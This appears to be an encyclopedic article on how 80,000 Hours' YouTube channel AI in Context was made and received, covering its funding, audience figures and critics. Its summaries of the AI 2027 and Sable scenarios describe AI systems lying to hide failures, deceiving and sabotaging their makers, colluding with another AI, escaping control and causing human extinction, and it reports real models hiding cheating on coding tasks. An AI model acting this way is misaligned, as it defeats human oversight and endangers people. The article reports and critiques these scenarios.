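# How the YouTube channel AI in Context was received

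## What AI in Context is and what its makers set out to do

AI in Context is a YouTube channel that makes documentary-style videos about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours launched it on July 9, 2025, with Aric Floyd as host. By April 2026 it had released three long videos, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our videos*. The first retells a forecast in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The second reconstructs how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages. The third is about a book arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would kill everyone. The channel found a large audience almost immediately, which its makers had not expected.

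### 80,000 Hours and its turn to video

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, advises people who want to spend their careers on large global problems. It does this through a website, a podcast, a job board and individual career advice. It came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and was part of a larger charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, until April 2025. Early in 2025 it narrowed its focus. In a review of its work since 2023, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that it now puts its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human, because it considers this the most pressing problem. Much of the public information about the channel's origins comes from 80,000 Hours itself, which admitted that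 brevity had made this review "more positively framed than it otherwise would be".

80,000 Hours decided to start a video program in mid-2024, because audiences were moving from text to video and its marketing team had already done well with videos on the world's most pressing problems. These included two on AI and biosecurity that the filmmaker Phoebe Brooks wrote and directed. The organization had also spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that these were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours then cut that spending and put more into its own content, starting with video.

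Chana Messinger became head of video in February 2025 and brought in Floyd, a former actor, who presents the videos and is their main scriptwriter. Brooks directs and edits. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 counts four video staff out of fifty. Writing slows the team down. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) describes a production cycle of nine to eleven weeks, including three or four for the script. The main shoot takes about three days, with a professional crew and cinema cameras. The first video cost about $50,000 in direct expenses and the second about $64,000, or roughly $160,000 and $174,000 with staff time. In May 2026 Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours advertised three jobs supporting Floyd, including one for a writer to work on the scripts.

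The work is funded by donations to 80,000 Hours, which had totaled about £45 million by January 2026, according to the organization's *Our donors*. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it gave 80,000 Hours $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. Those grants went to the organization, so the channel's share can't be worked out from them. 80,000 Hours says it has taken no corporate donations in exchange for promotion.

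According to the review, the program aims to cause career changes, raise the status of the relevant ideas and motivate people to act. An entertaining video could easily raise the ideas' status without causing career changes, and in mid-2025 the organization had not yet chosen metrics for judging the program.

### The AI 2027 video

The channel launched with its first long video, the 34-minute "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence". The video is about AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The nonprofit's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before.

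Messinger and Floyd wanted viewers to come away thinking that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might determine much of how the coming years and decades play out, and is not on track to go well. In their launch post, they explained why they preferred telling a story to arguing for these points directly. Nobody yet knew who they were, and they thought that a video on, say, why AI might pose an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) would depend more on trust that viewers already had. They thought a compelling story would hold people who had no reason to trust the channel, though at least one reader had the opposite intuition. They most hoped to reach thoughtful viewers who had lightly followed AI and weren't sure what to make of it.

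They also thought this particular story was credible. The 80,000 Hours newsletter *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* cites Kokotajlo's pre-ChatGPT predictions from 2021, the forecasting record of his co-author Eli Lifland, and the dozens of wargames behind the scenario.

80,000 Hours later played the video's audio in a podcast episode with Kokotajlo. The story begins in the summer of 2025, when AI companies are releasing their first agents, programs that can take an instruction and carry out a task online, often badly. The leading company is a fictional composite called OpenBrain. It trains Agent-0 with a hundred times the computing power used to train GPT-4, and prepares Agent-1 with a thousand times. OpenBrain designs Agent-1 mainly to speed up AI research and never releases the full version. By 2026, Agent-1 is making the company's research 50% faster. The rest of the plot depends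 on this feedback loop, in which each generation helps build the next and progress accelerates. Floyd compares the effect to March 2020, when infections doubled about every three days and went from hundreds to millions within weeks.

Meanwhile, companies start replacing office workers with a cheaper version of Agent-1, and China nationalizes its AI research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the files of numbers needed to run a copy of it. Agent-3, the first AI to program better than the best humans, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best engineers working at thirty times human speed.

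The story then turns to alignment, meaning whether an AI is really trying to do what people ask of it. Agent-2 mostly is, although it flatters its users. Agent-3 is not, because intense training has left it with goals nobody intended, and it lies to hide its failures. It has also stopped reasoning in English, so the safety team cannot follow its thinking. The team detects less lying over time, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or better at deception. Agent-3 then builds Agent-4, and 300,000 copies of Agent-4, running at fifty times human speed, make a year's progress in a week. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from its makers' and deliberately misleads them. When OpenBrain has it design Agent-5, it plans to align the new system to itself.

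Floyd interrupts the story to say that the deception is among its best-grounded parts. He cites real AI systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, and others that cheated on coding tasks and, when caught, learned to hide it. These asides matter to the makers' purpose because a fictional plot alone cannot show that any of the four points is true.

OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence, short of proof, that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower takes the story to the *New York Times*. A committee of ten executives and officials has to decide whether to freeze Agent-4 while China is only two months behind. Floyd asks viewers to pause the video and think about what they would do. The scenario then splits into two endings:

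- **The race ending**, which is the scenario authors' best guess, starts with a vote of six to four to carry on. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs and leave the problem. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust with profitable products and cures for diseases, and the government and the military come to depend on it. In 2028 it secretly coordinates with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. The two stoke an arms race, then arrange a peace treaty under which both countries hand over to a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 bears humans no malice. It reshapes the Earth for its own purposes, and humanity dies out because it is in the way.
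- **The slowdown ending** starts with a vote of six to four the other way. Outside researchers help to establish that Agent-4 has been sabotaging research, and OpenBrain shuts it down and returns to older systems. It then builds a new line, starting with Safer-1, which reasons only in English so that people can check it. The president consolidates the other American AI projects, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power. By 2028 Safer-4 is far smarter than any human and aligned with human goals, and it helps to negotiate a real treaty with China. Fusion power, cures and a universal basic income follow. Control of Safer-4, however, stays with the ten members of the committee.

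Even the good outcome leaves a tiny group in charge of most of the world's resources, which the video presents as a danger in itself.

Floyd does not present the scenario as a prediction, and he thinks events are very unlikely to unfold exactly this way. He plays clips of experts who object to parts of it, then tells viewers that none of them doubts a "wild future" and they differ only over how soon it will come. That is true of the experts who expect AGI to take a decade or more, or who guess 2031. It fits the others less well. One calls the ease of alignment in the slowdown ending a fantasy and another thinks the public would accept neither ending, and neither of these objections is about timing.

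Floyd's three takeaways are close to the makers' four points. He says that AGI could be here soon, that by default we should not expect to be ready, and that the matter concerns geopolitics, jobs and power as well as technology. He offers viewers a third option besides enthusiasm and dismissal, which is "to stress out about it a lot and maybe do something about ...". The video's description links to reading, courses, jobs and volunteer work. Floyd also asks viewers to comment, talk to friends and family, and send the video to someone who might value it, perhaps their member of Congress.

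### The MechaHitler video

The second long video, "If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One", came out on October 2, 2025, and covers a real event. By 80,000 Hours' account, Grok, the xAI chatbot that can post directly to Musk's social network, changed in less than twelve hours from a fairly neutral commentator into a sexually harassing, Nazi-minded troll that called itself "MechaHitler". The video traces the change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. xAI used that prompt by accident, but it closely resembled the one the company had intended to use. The video also covers how xAI operates, its attitude to safety, and Musk's shift from prominent advocate of caution to a more mixed position.

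The team chose the incident because many people would have heard of it and it gave them an excuse to explain loss of control over AI, concentration of power, the race between companies, and jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to break its own rules. They suspected that the first video had succeeded through high production values, a story and a length of 35 to 40 minutes, and they also wanted to test whether they could repeat that success with a story they had written themselves.

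They hoped to give viewers ways of thinking about AI, such as watching trend lines and looking at companies' incentives. In December 2025, Messinger looked back on both videos and wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but was not sure what.

### The If Anyone Builds It video

For the third video, the makers returned to the argument they had put off in July 2025. When they reviewed their work, they felt they had been "circling around the central message", according to 80,000 Hours' announcement. The AI 2027 story was about one scenario and the Grok story was about one failure. They wanted to go through a whole argument for existential risk from losing control of AI at least once. The channel was no longer unknown by then, so their original reason for avoiding that argument was weaker, though they did not give this as their motive.

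AI in Context made a video about the recent bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of the AI systems they train, and that a system much smarter than humans with goals different from ours would probably wipe us out. Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced the video in *New Video* on March 10, 2026. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the team also spoke to people with a range of views on the book, including the congressman Bill Foster, Donald Trump's former AI adviser Dean Ball and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The makers say that they don't agree with everything in the book and that they make clear in the video where they differ.

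The video adapts the book's fictional scenario, in which a company trains an AI called Sable that escapes its control, starts a pandemic and eventually causes human extinction. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes, which the team made to save time or to bring Sable closer to existing systems. In the book, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and reasons in strings of 16,384 numbers instead of words. It runs as one mind across 200,000 processors, and in sixteen hours it has more thoughts than a person could have in fourteen thousand years. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. The video's Sable reasons in tokens, the chunks of text that current language models use, and runs as many separate copies. It also retrains itself directly, whereas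 the book's Sable works its preferred thoughts into its answers so that the company's next round of training will reinforce them.

These edits change the argument as well as the plot, because a viewer of the video has to accept fewer technical breakthroughs than a reader of the book. The makers wanted to show that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without them. The argument's other steps still need defending, especially the claim that such a system would end up with goals hostile to human survival.

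The team also tried harder to tell viewers what to do next, having concluded that it could have done this better before. A new landing page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, directs people to introductions to AI risk, resources for building skills, or help finding a job in the field, depending on what they need. It offers a newsletter and a free book to those who sign up. Further down, it links to criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, including some by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

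## What viewers and other video makers said

The team expected the AI 2027 video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It got nearly two million in its first week, according to 80,000 Hours, which had announced it in a newsletter to about 500,000 people. It had six million views when the MechaHitler video came out in October 2025, 8.9 million in December, and more than ten million by March 10, 2026.

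The makers doubted that they could repeat the success of their first video. In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi and what it means*, their launch post for the MechaHitler video, they wrote that it might well have been "lightning in a bottle" and that they expected "a huge regression to the mean". The second video got fewer views than the first, but had 2.7 million by December and more than three million by March. The If Anyone Builds It video had passed one million by May 2026, according to *Open position* (2026), a job advertisement from 80,000 Hours.

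### The audience figures

In her December 2025 retrospective, Messinger published detailed numbers for the first two videos. Watch hours are the total hours of video played by all viewers.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes | 363,413 (about 4% of views) | 156,203 (about 5.7%) |
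| Comments | 35,000 (0.4%) | 14,500 (0.5%) |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

The AI 2027 video had been out three months longer, which accounts for some of its lead. Anyone can check the views and likes on YouTube, but only the channel's owner can see the watch hours and the average share of the video watched. Those figures come from Messinger's post, and she warned that she had drafted parts of it with language models and that some mistakes might remain.

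A view means only that somebody started the video, and one person can account for several. Whether people start a video depends heavily on its title and its thumbnail, the still image that YouTube shows beside the title. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk for his channel Species, described one that flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then got ten million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* explains that the AI in Context team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch, and tests them against each other for about six hours at a time. Some of the thumbnails feature a glowing comment from a viewer.

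The subject also helped, and Messinger thinks it was probably a major factor. In *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much of the channel's success came from its presenter, script and production and how much from public interest in AI. The contributor also pointed to a Species video that had reached eight million views in three weeks. A BBC World Service video about AI 2027 was also unusually successful, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average.

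The MechaHitler video partly tested whether the makers' style could draw a large audience without AI 2027, because the team had to find and write that story itself. Its 2.7 million views suggest that it can, although a scandal involving Elon Musk is a well-known subject. Messinger guesses that the video did less well than the AI 2027 one because people shared it less, its second half "trails off" emotionally and the channel was no longer new. Links from outside YouTube brought in 4% of the AI 2027 video's traffic and 1.1% of the MechaHitler video's.

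Both videos also reached well beyond 80,000 Hours' existing audience. The organization's newsletter cannot account for millions of views, and the AI 2027 video's click-through rate rose over time as YouTube showed it to viewers who had never heard of 80,000 Hours.

Watch hours are a better measure of attention. People spent 1.4 million hours watching the AI 2027 video, enough for about 2.5 million complete viewings of its 34 minutes. The actual number must be much lower, since many people left partway through. This matters because Floyd's takeaways and his appeal for action come at the end.

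The average shares are harder to interpret. Replying to Messinger, the forum user Mihkel Viires pointed out that long videos lose more of their audience, and that the averages are impressive in absolute terms, at about 10 minutes for the first video and 13.5 minutes for the second. But dividing Messinger's watch hours by her view counts gives a little over nine minutes for both. She doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether people watched the MechaHitler video for longer on average.

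Messinger asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, what numbers are typical on YouTube. By its standards, the videos did well on likes (it called 4% to 6% of views strong) and about normally or better on new subscribers. They did poorly on comments (it gave 0.5% to 2% as typical) and on the average share of each video watched (it called 40% to 50% solid). Messinger thought that last standard was far too high. The organization's earlier videos on AI and biosecurity had averaged 23.3% and 34.8%, so the new ones were at least in line with those. She may well be right, but the chatbot's other standards have no better support, so the favorable comparisons are just as doubtful.

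Messinger also reports that 97.3% of the votes on the AI 2027 video were likes. With 363,413 likes, that implies only about 10,000 dislikes. But roughly 8.5 million views came without a vote, and viewers who found the video silly could simply have closed it. Messinger and Floyd had also asked for likes in their launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, telling readers that liking the video and leaving even a short comment would help more people see it. Those readers can't have supplied more than a small part of the likes, so the ratio is still good evidence that most people who voted enjoyed the video, though it doesn't show whether they believed it.

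None of these figures show who was watching or whether they did anything afterward, and Messinger acknowledges that the team lacks good data on both. In January 2026 she hoped to settle on a measure of impact within a quarter or two. That spring, 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for an assistant to Floyd, listed viewer research as something the new hire might do in quieter weeks.

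### What people liked

In the comments Messinger quotes, viewers most often praised how the videos look. One placed the channel "leagues beyond everyone else in production value", though she lists that comment under both videos, so at least one attribution is probably a mistake. Others praised the research and the writing, and one called the MechaHitler video "peak journalism". The team arrived at the look partly by accident, having aimed for something closer to the news site Vox's explainers. It cost a fair amount to achieve, and it made some viewers suspicious. Messinger says people like to guess that Floyd or the whole AI 2027 video is AI-generated, because they are "too perfect".

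Floyd himself is the other main thing people praise. A viewer of the MechaHitler video told him that his "gentle, well informed voice" had broken their heart. Messinger credits Floyd's charm and earnestness, and thinks it matters that he understands the subject deeply and has formed his own opinions about it.

One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum had been avoiding anything about AI 2027 for mental health reasons, but found the video very approachable and said that Floyd's demeanor and the style helped with the dark content. Someone on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, had already read AI 2027 but got more emotional watching the video, and valued it for that reason. Another forum reader liked the storytelling but was left with some dread and a feeling that nothing could be done, and asked for more practical steps in later videos.

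Most of these forum readers already know the arguments, so they are a poor guide to whether a newcomer can follow the videos. Some of them worried that newcomers would struggle. When Messinger and Floyd announced the If Anyone Builds It video, Jacob Peacock, who has worked on research into documentaries about factory farming, praised the production and the story but thought the video might be too technical for a general audience. He asked whether the team had tested it on viewers. Simon Newstead also admired the production but had trouble with the plot. He couldn't tell how Sable, the escaped AI, had stopped its competitors, why its virus stopped at 10%, or why it went on to cause human extinction. The makers had already simplified the book's scenario, but Newstead still lost track of the AI's reasons, which the argument depends on.

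### What people disliked

Messinger also lists complaints from YouTube commenters. We can be fairly confident that people made these complaints, since she had no obvious reason to invent criticism of her own work. But she chose them from nearly 50,000 comments and gives no counts, so the list doesn't show how common each complaint was or whether she left out harsher ones.

Viewers called both videos alarmist. They also complained that the AI 2027 video was too speculative, framed events as a contest between the United States and China, and was too credulous about what AI can do. Messinger doesn't elaborate on the objection to the framing, but the race with China does drive much of the plot.

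The complaints about speculation and credulity call for different answers. A viewer could think superintelligence is possible and still find a story with dates and vote counts too speculative. Floyd's own caveat about the scenario partly addresses that complaint. The commenters who found the video credulous objected to its premise. They held that language models are just "prediction tools" and can't reach superintelligence, so caveats about the dates wouldn't address their objection.

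Some viewers thought the MechaHitler video was too hard on Musk and called it "political" or "woke". Others thought it was too soft on him, and one suspected that the makers were being generous "for legal reasons". Messinger felt that the comments were balanced between the two sides and that very few people seemed angry, and she thought the team had handled the nuance well.

Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of fairness, because almost any video about Musk would attract them. Some viewers also rejected the idea that nobody had intended to make Grok problematic, and thought the video gave too much benefit of the doubt. The balance of angry comments can't settle whether anyone at xAI intended it. Some evidence in the video supports these viewers, because the accidental prompt closely resembled the intended one.

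### Hank Green and other prominent viewers

Hank Green, an author and YouTuber known for the science channel SciShow, recommended the MechaHitler video in a post to his own channel's followers. He told them to watch it and then watch it again, "so that YouTube knows to show it to every person on the internet". According to Messinger, Green hadn't posted there about anyone else's channel in the previous year. She calls his recommendation "by far the craziest thing" that happened with the video.

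Green's recommendation had surprisingly little visible effect. Messinger found no noticeable rise in views from it. She guesses that it brought in subscribers, since many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green, but the subscriber graph shows no obvious bump. She lists links from other people among the things that probably matter less to a video's success, but says they might have diffuse benefits. When 80,000 Hours reported on the video in March 2026, it mentioned Green's recommendation right after the figure of three million views, so a reader could easily assume that the recommendation had led to the views.

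Green was recommending a video about a real incident in which a chatbot posted antisemitic messages, and his praise doesn't extend to the channel's central concern that AI might kill everyone. In a statement for a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, he wrote that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He added that he is a very optimistic person and that the technology is very weird. He had recently interviewed critics of AI hype, as well as Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on his personal channel without sponsorship. SciShow had also run an episode paid for by ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI.

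The MechaHitler video later won the People's Voice award for Best Documentary Storytelling, according to the Webby Awards' *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026). The Webbys honor work on the internet. In each category, an academy picks the main prize and the public votes for the People's Voice award, as The National's *Zayed Award film series wins top honours at Webby Awards* (2026) explains. A public vote favors entrants with many followers, so the award is probably better evidence of the audience's enthusiasm than of what documentary makers thought.

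Some people in the video business liked the channel's work. A former producer at Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, told Floyd he had "killed it" on camera. Someone at another large channel showed a colleague the opening of the AI 2027 video because it was "genius". The channels of the musician Jacob Collier and the productivity YouTuber Ali Abdaal subscribed to AI in Context, though Messinger notes that the team already knew Abdaal.

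She also reports "good feedback" on the AI 2027 video from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who is known for warning about its dangers. She doesn't quote him, so it's unclear whether he was praising the filmmaking, the accuracy or both. The difference matters because few viewers are better placed to judge the technical claims.

Two people in the online chat of Constellation, a center for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, said they would recommend the AI 2027 video to a friend who was going to read or watch only one thing about AI risk. They have presumably tried to explain their work to friends, so their choice is some evidence in the video's favor. But they already accept most of what the video says, and Messinger doesn't report how any friends reacted.

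## Charges of alarmism and persuasion, and the replies

Many of the channel's most detailed critics also come from effective altruism or the AI safety community. They mostly object to the AI 2027 video, and they criticize its methods of persuasion at least as much as its claims about AI. Other critics attack the funding of AI safety outreach in general, without mentioning AI in Context.

### Missing caveats

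On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic argued that the AI 2027 video leaves out three things viewers need to know about the scenario. First, the scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, so anyone who doesn't share them has little reason to accept its conclusions. Second, critics of its forecasting model say the model's assumptions largely determine the result, regardless of the data. Third, the forecast extrapolates from a graph by METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, and several writers think the graph can't support such predictions.

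METR's graph shows each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI 2027 forecasting model allows this horizon to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. That assumption can matter more than the data. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it started at one minute or one hour. Researchers can measure the starting point and the recent pace, but they have to guess whether each doubling will keep taking 10% less time.

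The blogger titotal made this curve a main target of a long critique of AI 2027. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, praises the critique and notes that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had released an updated model that fixed some of the problems. The response's author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2026, covers when time horizons "go infinite".

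Floyd never mentions METR, time horizons or the forecasting model in the video. He introduces AI 2027 as a thoroughly researched "month by month prediction" and stresses how often Kokotajlo has been right. Titotal also pointed out that 2027 was not the median forecast of any of the authors, who were arguing only that it was plausible. Floyd doesn't say this either, though it would have taken only one sentence, so a viewer could easily think that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027.

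The critic's case is weaker on uncertainty in general. Floyd says events are very unlikely to follow the scenario exactly, that it "is not prophecy", and that he doesn't want to accept it uncritically. One expert in his clips says there is no trend you can literally extrapolate to the date of full automation. This is close to the critic's own point, but the clip is short and Floyd doesn't explain why it matters.

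The critic also thought the video insinuates that most experts accept the scenario's main assumptions. Floyd doesn't say that. His remark that nobody doubts a "wild future" covers only the experts he has just shown, and he quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that "many" skeptical experts think superintelligence may come within a decade or two. But Floyd's first takeaway is that "no grand discovery" seems to stand between us and AGI. The critic cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Floyd should have told viewers that his view was a minority one.

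The survey contradicts Floyd's takeaway more than it contradicts AI 2027. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours, in the podcast episode that includes the video's audio, that he expects companies to automate AI research first, and that the automated researchers will then find the new paradigms people say are missing. So someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still find the scenario plausible. The critic also cites a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, whose median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's, but concedes that such surveys may not be reliable.

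Clara Torres Latorre, another forum user, also complained that AI 2027 mostly ignores METR's warnings about its own data. She showed the video to some people she knew, and they dismissed the channel as more AI hype or doom. She doesn't say how many, and we have only her summary of their reactions. But they saw the video because she showed it to them, so they may resemble the viewers who close it without voting or commenting. She added that she hadn't seen the makers engage with the complaint that the video was too speculative. Messinger's retrospective lists that complaint but doesn't answer it.

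Torres Latorre also withdrew her claim that 80,000 Hours had admitted that a video built on arguments would have depended more on existing trust. She blamed an AI search tool for the supposed mistake, but Messinger and Floyd had said almost exactly that in their launch post.

### Technical objections and the progress since

Other critics doubted that the technology could get as far as the scenario requires. Chugg and Masrani reacted to the video in *Disbelieving AI 2027*, a 2025 episode of their podcast Increments. According to their notes, they discussed its arguments from authority, its reasoning from trends and the incentives of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. They also made fun of the blocks that Floyd uses to represent computing power, since a bigger model also needs more data. They cited an estimate that suitable training data will run out around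 2027 or 2028, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* as evidence that companies can't fill the gap with data generated by AI.

*Superintelligence?*, an undated essay on the University of Texas computer science department's website, raises two other obstacles. A language model predicts the next word from its context, the text it can take into account at once, and the author thinks superintelligence would need an effectively infinite context. The largest context the essay mentions is 100 million tokens. The author also expects more data and computing power to bring only marginal gains, and so predicts a sudden plateau, but immediately adds "Or not?" The essay objects to the idea that the world is ending in two years, which suggests that it dates from 2025. By December 2025, YouTube commenters had made the related objection that language models are just "prediction tools".

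The plateau didn't come. Models can do programming work that would take a skilled person many hours, whatever limits next-word prediction may have.

However, this doesn't confirm the scenario. AI 2027 also depends on the systems acquiring goals that nobody intended, hiding them, and gaining control of governments and armies, and success at long programming tasks doesn't show any of these things. Progress could be just as rapid if alignment turned out to be easy.

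The progress also doesn't excuse the missing caveats. People who watched in July 2025 couldn't know how fast AI would improve afterward. To decide how far to trust the forecast, they needed to know how much of it was guesswork, even if every guess later turned out to be right.

### A story instead of an argument

Matt Reardon wrote a critique of the AI 2027 video. Messinger summarizes the critique as mostly about the video not making an argument. Reardon used to work at 80,000 Hours, and he and Messinger co-host a podcast, *Expected Volume*, with one episode about the video. These ties make it hard to attribute his objection to hostility toward the channel or its subject.

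The charge is mostly right, though the video does contain some reasoning, particularly about how an AI could become misaligned. Developers train a model by rewarding its behavior, and a model may behave well only to pass the test, much as a job applicant may profess enthusiasm when they just want to get paid, so good behavior is weak evidence of good goals. But when Agent-3 goes wrong, Floyd just says that the training pressure was so intense that the model developed different goals. He doesn't argue that this is likely, or explain why better training wouldn't prevent it. The only support the video offers for that step is some examples of current systems cheating.

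The video also includes a defense of telling a story. Revenue, computing power and test scores are all rising, and nobody knows how these trends will interact with jobs and politics, so it helps to think through one possible future in detail. This is a good reason to write a scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

Messinger and Floyd had thought a story would work better for a channel that nobody knew yet. A forum reader questioned this choice because they thought a specific set of predictions requires more trust in the presenter than an abstract model that states its assumptions and the alternative explanations. Viewers can reject a premise of an explicit argument and see what is left, but with a story they have to rely on the storyteller to have chosen plausible events. Each added detail also makes the story less likely to happen as told, even as it becomes easier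 to imagine.

The two sides may be talking about different things. Strangers will probably watch a good story for longer than a lecture, and the audience figures fit that. But they need to trust a storyteller more than a lecturer before they have good reason to believe what they are told.

According to Messinger, Reardon thought the channel did better with the MechaHitler video. Messinger doesn't give Reardon's reasons, but one is probably that the video covers real events. Viewers could look up Grok's posts themselves, and the makers could use the posts as evidence about how AI companies behave. The makers went further toward answering Reardon in the If Anyone Builds It video, which sets out a full argument for existential risk alongside its fictional scenario.

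### Fear without anything to do

The forum reader who felt dread after the AI 2027 video also compared it to environmentalists' warnings that everyone will die by 2030. The reader thought stories like this sensationalize the issue, and worried especially about young viewers, such as college students who would graduate after 2027. On LessWrong, a reader of Messinger and Floyd's launch post asked whether the two had a way to work out how "doom-y" to sound to people new to the subject.

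The comparison with environmentalists points to a risk for the channel, because warnings that give dates can discredit a cause when the dates pass without the predicted events, even if the danger is real. Floyd's caveats partly protect the makers, but many people will remember "AI 2027" better than the caveats.

The video does suggest things viewers can do. Floyd says people can still fight for rules requiring AI companies to be transparent, and he asks for better research, better policy and more accountability. One speaker thinks companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence until they can make it safe and democratically controlled. The 80,000 Hours newsletter also linked to advice from the AI 2027 authors on what readers can do about the scenario. But most of this is more useful to someone who might change careers than to someone with a settled job and a free evening, who can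 mainly talk to people and share the video.

In a comment on Messinger's retrospective, Stien, who works on evaluating animal charities, suggested that the makers first decide what they want. They could ask viewers to post their worries and questions if they want public discussion, but should prepare viewers to contact their representatives if they want political pressure. Messinger replied that Stien was basically right. The third video came with clearer next steps, but a forum reader still wanted its landing page to suggest options besides a career in AI safety, such as donating or meeting people.

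### The job board

The most practical dispute was over where the AI 2027 video sent viewers. A forum critic followed its links and reported about a week later that a prominent path led to careers advice and then to 80,000 Hours' job board, where three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies are trying to build AGI, which the video had presented as a possible cause of human extinction. 80,000 Hours also has an article on whether to work at such companies, but the critic found the link to it much less obvious.

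The critic, an academic who had co-written a report with OpenAI researchers, made three arguments against steering people to these companies:

- Some safety work has helped the companies to ship products and make their systems more capable.
- Policy staff with good intentions have made the companies look more trustworthy than they are. The critic had come to trust OpenAI more through the joint report, at a time when its leaders were putting clauses in contracts that could take away departing employees' equity if they criticized the company.
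- Company jobs have drawn ethically motivated people away from universities, which could otherwise provide independent criticism and advice to governments.

Kokotajlo, whose scenario the video retells, had risked most of his family's wealth to be free to criticize OpenAI. The critic estimated that tens of thousands of people would go on to the job board, assuming that 1% of viewers considered changing careers. That estimate is probably too high, since many people who consider changing careers never click on a link.

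Another commenter called the video good but wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing any jobs at these companies, and said that some of the listed jobs involved lobbying or making AI more capable. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that its policy is not to post roles that advance capabilities at the leading companies. It aims to list jobs that contribute meaningfully to safety, and it welcomes reports of any that are safety jobs in name only.

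A third commenter said that the board describes its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, which implies that doing them well is good for the world. The commenter argued that if 80,000 Hours thought a job was harmful and wanted a more careful person to do it, it should say so. The staff member answered that 80,000 Hours would not list such a job, because this would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". The staff member added that it might list a job that the average applicant would do harmfully but a user of the board would do well, but couldn't think of any examples.

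These replies clarify which jobs 80,000 Hours means to list but don't address the academic's narrower complaint about prominence and warnings. The academic had proposed keeping company jobs out of the top places during a launch week, labeling them as high-risk, or sending people through the article on working at AI companies first. 80,000 Hours could do any of these without deciding that the jobs are harmful. These measures would also suit the newcomers a viral video attracts, who are likely to know less about these companies than the board's usual visitors.

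### Who pays for the warnings

The criticism of funding reported here concerns AI safety outreach in general and does not name AI in Context. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for *Fortune* that David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI and crypto adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms.

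Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential but poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups are more fragmented than Sacks suggests, and that a risk shouldn't be dismissed because wealthy people agree it is serious.

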